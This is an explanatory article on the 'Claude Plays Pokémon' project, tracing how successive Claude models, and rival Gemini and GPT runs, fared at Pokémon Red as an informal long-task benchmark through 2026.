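Whenever a new Claude model came out, Hershey tried the game again. His most common change was to delete parts of the prompt. He had filled it with warnings against particular mistakes. He called these warnings band-aids, and newer models played better without them.

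### From a Slack channel to Twitch

The earliest model known to have tried the game was Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024. The Information reports that it couldn't start the game when Hershey set it up. In the MLOps Community interview, Hershey began his account with its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so he may have run the older model later for comparison.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got out of the character's house and wandered around. Hershey told Engadget that even this had taken him an "ungodly number of hours" of tinkering. The updated version in October got its first Pokémon and went a little further. Inc. reports that the June version had already caught a Pokémon and left the starting town. Hershey's account is probably more reliable, because Inc. also gives the wrong month for the October update, but neither version got far in either account.

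Hershey posted clips of the attempts in an internal Anthropic Slack channel and joked that he was Claude's social media manager. Diane Penn, who led product research at Anthropic, told Inc. that more people joined the channel every time Claude caught a Pokémon or won a battle. Hershey considered making the project public that autumn but decided against it because the October model would have been stuck after about 12 hours and wouldn't have been very interesting to watch.

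Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than earlier models, beating three gym leaders. Hershey credited its "extended thinking", which let the model work through a problem at length before answering. His customers had often complained that earlier models made false assumptions and couldn't drop them. The new model also stuck to false assumptions, sometimes for hours, but it usually tried something else eventually.

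Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and published a chart of the Pokémon results the same day in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). The chart plots how far each Sonnet model got against the number of actions it took. Claude 3 Sonnet never left the house, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won its third badge. Penn said the company wanted tests that more people could understand, and that the usual tests no longer showed how much each model had improved.

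When Hershey learned that his project would be part of the announcement, he and a small team hurriedly set up a stream on the live-video site Twitch. The channel's description, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*, called it "a passion project made by a person who loves Claude and loves Pokémon".

That was a fair description of how the project began, but by this point the project was also advertising. Some viewers wrote in the chat that the stream had persuaded them to pay for Claude.

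They especially liked that Claude had, as they believed, named its rival in the game Waclaud, after the Super Mario villains Wario and Waluigi. Hershey admitted that Anthropic's staff had chosen the name in a poll and put it in the prompt.

Within days Claude was stuck in Mt. Moon. Hershey told MLOps Community he was amazed that 1,500 people were still watching after Claude had been in one spot for two days. He thought the stream had the right kind of tension, because Claude would do something stupid for a long time and then suddenly solve the problem.

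### Criticism of the play

Claude played badly. On its second run it took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, Bradshaw reported, while an average person can finish the whole game in 26. GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* called its reasoning "atrocious". Claude had spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, which requires going through a house and down a path. When it finally got through the house, it jumped off a ledge and landed back in the city.

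Another promising run ended because Claude didn't realise it had to talk to a character named Bill. After more than a month and several restarts, it still hadn't finished the game.

Hershey didn't dispute any of this when Engadget put it to him. He said he could easily have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that would only have tested whether it could follow instructions. "Claude is pretty good at that," he said. "I knew that. We all knew that." He wanted to find out how Claude would behave on a very long task when nobody told it what to do.

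This is a good answer to anyone who thought the project had failed because Claude didn't win, but it doesn't make Claude's play any better. Most of the problems critics saw were relevant to Hershey's customers. An agent that deletes correct notes after misreading its situation could do the same with a company's records. The time comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which stopped to write a paragraph before nearly every move, but Claude also needed thousands of attempts to leave a cave, and a person wouldn't.

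In the first week, Hershey told The Information that he doubted Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. Even if it escaped Mt. Moon, he expected it to struggle in the Safari Zone, which the player has to cross in a limited number of steps. When asked whether finishing the game would mean that artificial general intelligence, an AI as capable as a person in all areas, had arrived, he said it "would definitely make me question some things".

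Hershey told Engadget in April 2025 that a future model might gain "a small, tiny set of skills", beat the game and make the test uninteresting. He had no long-term plan for the project, but expected to keep trying new models and showing people the results.

### Rival streams and later runs

In May 2025, Anthropic restarted the game on stage at its developer conference, with the new Claude Opus 4 playing. Anthropic had praised the notes the model took while playing, but in the company's own tests the model had apparently won only three badges, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

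Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished first, completing Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the game, that month. Joel Z, a software engineer with no connection to Google, had seen Hershey's stream and set up a similar one for Gemini.

The two projects used different harnesses, the software through which a model plays the game, and Gemini's gave it more help. For this reason, TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* warned that the win didn't prove Gemini was the better model. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that Joel Z was still changing Gemini's harness while Gemini played, and credits Hershey with more or less inventing the benchmark.

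OpenAI's models completed Pokémon Red later that year. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3. These figures can't be compared directly with Claude's, because a step in one harness may do much more than a step in another.

By January 2026 the game was well enough known as a test that the Wall Street Journal wrote about it. Hershey told the paper that the game let Anthropic evaluate a model "in a quantitative way", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong*. He was also applying what he learned from the project directly to customers' systems, according to a summary of the Journal's report in *Anthropic updates Claude’s founding document*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

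The summary gives no examples of the lessons, but they are most likely about memory. A customer's agent that works for hours also produces more text than the model can hold, so someone has to decide what it should keep. This is a guess, but it would fit the reason Hershey gave for starting the project.

### How Claude finally finished

Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, got much further than any earlier Claude model, though very slowly. The fullest account is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), by Bradshaw and a friend, who had both followed the stream. To get through an office building called Silph Co., the player needs a key card on the floor. Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless and spent weeks searching the building, taking about 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for everything before it.

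The Safari Zone, which had worried Hershey, took only about 8,000. A mansion where switches open and close the doors then took 112,000, because Claude kept writing incorrect notes about what each switch did.

Opus 4.5 eventually won all eight badges but got stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to get through. It had taken about 230,000 steps in total by the time *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* was written. Opus 4.6 replaced it in early 2026 and reached the cave in only 30,000 steps, but then stayed there for months.

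For the next model, Opus 4.7, Hershey gave Claude two new tools, one to enlarge part of the screen and one to save screenshots for Claude to revisit later. Claude could also now press more buttons in a single step. Other changes to the harness had made the game harder, such as the removal of the second Claude that checked for mistakes and of some of the general advice in the prompt.

Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026, about 15 months after the stream began. Bradshaw and the friend attribute the win mainly to better vision. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches without the screen-enlarging tool Hershey had added, so the tool probably didn't solve the problem.

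Other viewers gave different explanations in the comments. One recalled that Opus 4.6 had also noticed the switch but usually dismissed it as decoration, which would make its failure one of reasoning more than sight. Another thought the extra button presses had helped more than the zoom tool, because they let Claude escape random battles without filling up its context window.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier models had often used Dig to escape from a cave when they got confused, which undid their progress on its puzzles.

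Nobody seems to have tested the older models with the new harness, so there's no way to separate the model's improvement from Hershey's changes. Bradshaw and the friend didn't consider Opus 4.7 a big leap over the two models before it. Their explanation is close to Hershey's suggestion a year earlier that Claude might be missing only a few small skills. Hershey doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the win.

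Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also dates the win to May and puts the run at about 112,000 steps. That number may be a mix-up, since Bradshaw and the friend give the same one for Opus 4.5's time in the mansion.

In June, Claude Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had once needed longer than that to get out of Mt. Moon. Fable 5 used only screenshots, without the maps, navigation tool or memory data that Hershey had built for earlier models.
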